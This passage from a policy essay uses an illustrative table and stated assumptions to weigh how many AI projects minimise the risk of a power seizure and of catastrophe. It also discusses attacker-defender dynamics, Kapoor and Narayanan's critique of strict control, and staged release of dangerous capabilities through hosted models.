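|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 2% | 5.9% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 3% | 2.7% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.4% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 9.6% | almost 0% | 9.6% |

With these invented figures, the safest number of capable actors is four. The first rival cuts the chance that an attempt to seize power succeeds from 100% to 30%, which meets the requirement that each doubling of the number of actors more than halve it. After a few more rivals, little of that risk remains, but the risk from independent catastrophes keeps growing with each added actor. In the race where teams know only their own capability, a few extra teams also lowered the risk, though for a different reason.

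The result is sensitive to the inputs. If competition led the projects to cut corners, so that each had a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe on its own, the best number of projects would be three, and the total risk would be 11.2%, barely below the 12.7% for a single project. Rivals also provide less of a check if one project pulls far ahead. The number of projects makes no difference if they all obey the same government and that government is the one seizing power, so five American companies may be much less of a check on Washington than on one another.

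A single project could avoid some of these dangers by giving more people a say in its decisions than have access to its technology. As with the unilateralist's curse, a majority vote would prevent many honest mistakes. Most of the voters could work outside the project, if they could see its evidence and stop it. A vote would do much less against an abusive project, which can withhold the evidence or ignore the result.

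### When one success cannot be undone

People who favour strict control can accept much of this and still object that defenders would have to stop every attack if a single success could devastate civilization, as in Bostrom's vulnerable world. Attackers will look for the hospital that hasn't installed the update. If each of 1,000 hospitals independently has a 99.9% chance of installing it in time, the chance that all of them do is only 37%.

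The path to safety may also be more dangerous than the starting point. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, more effort by both sides helps attackers until defenders have found half of the flaws. Suppose each usable flaw carries a 0.1% chance per year of an irreversible disaster. If each side finds 10 of every 100 flaws, the chance of disaster over a decade is about 9%. If both sides instead improve steadily from 10 to 90 over the decade, the chance is about 18%. If they then reach 99, it falls to about 1% a decade, so society gains a great deal if it survives the transition. A regime that gave defenders the better tools first could reduce the danger during that period, which is a reason for a temporary restriction even when wide access is the goal.

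Kapoor and Narayanan reply in their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay that strict control can also fail all at once. A government that relies on it may neglect other defences, so one technical breakthrough that made powerful models cheap to train could leave everyone exposed. Their objection is strongest against a regime that spends its time only on keeping others out, and much weaker against one that also uses the time to strengthen hospitals and power grids, as Toner recommends. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have been slow to do this, because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas restricting a few companies is simpler.

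*AI as Normal Technology* concedes that nonproliferation might be necessary if AI became a superintelligence. For now, it recommends cautiously encouraging competition and open models while preparing to change course if the evidence changes. But if *β* were 0.5 for some capability, policymakers could change course for hosted models but not for weights already published.

This difference favours widening access to the most dangerous capabilities in stages, on hosted models. Developers could admit more defenders at each stage and measure whether the defenders repair weaknesses faster than attackers exploit them. That would give governments some evidence about *β* while they could still act on it. This would work only until someone publishes a comparable model, which may currently take only months.
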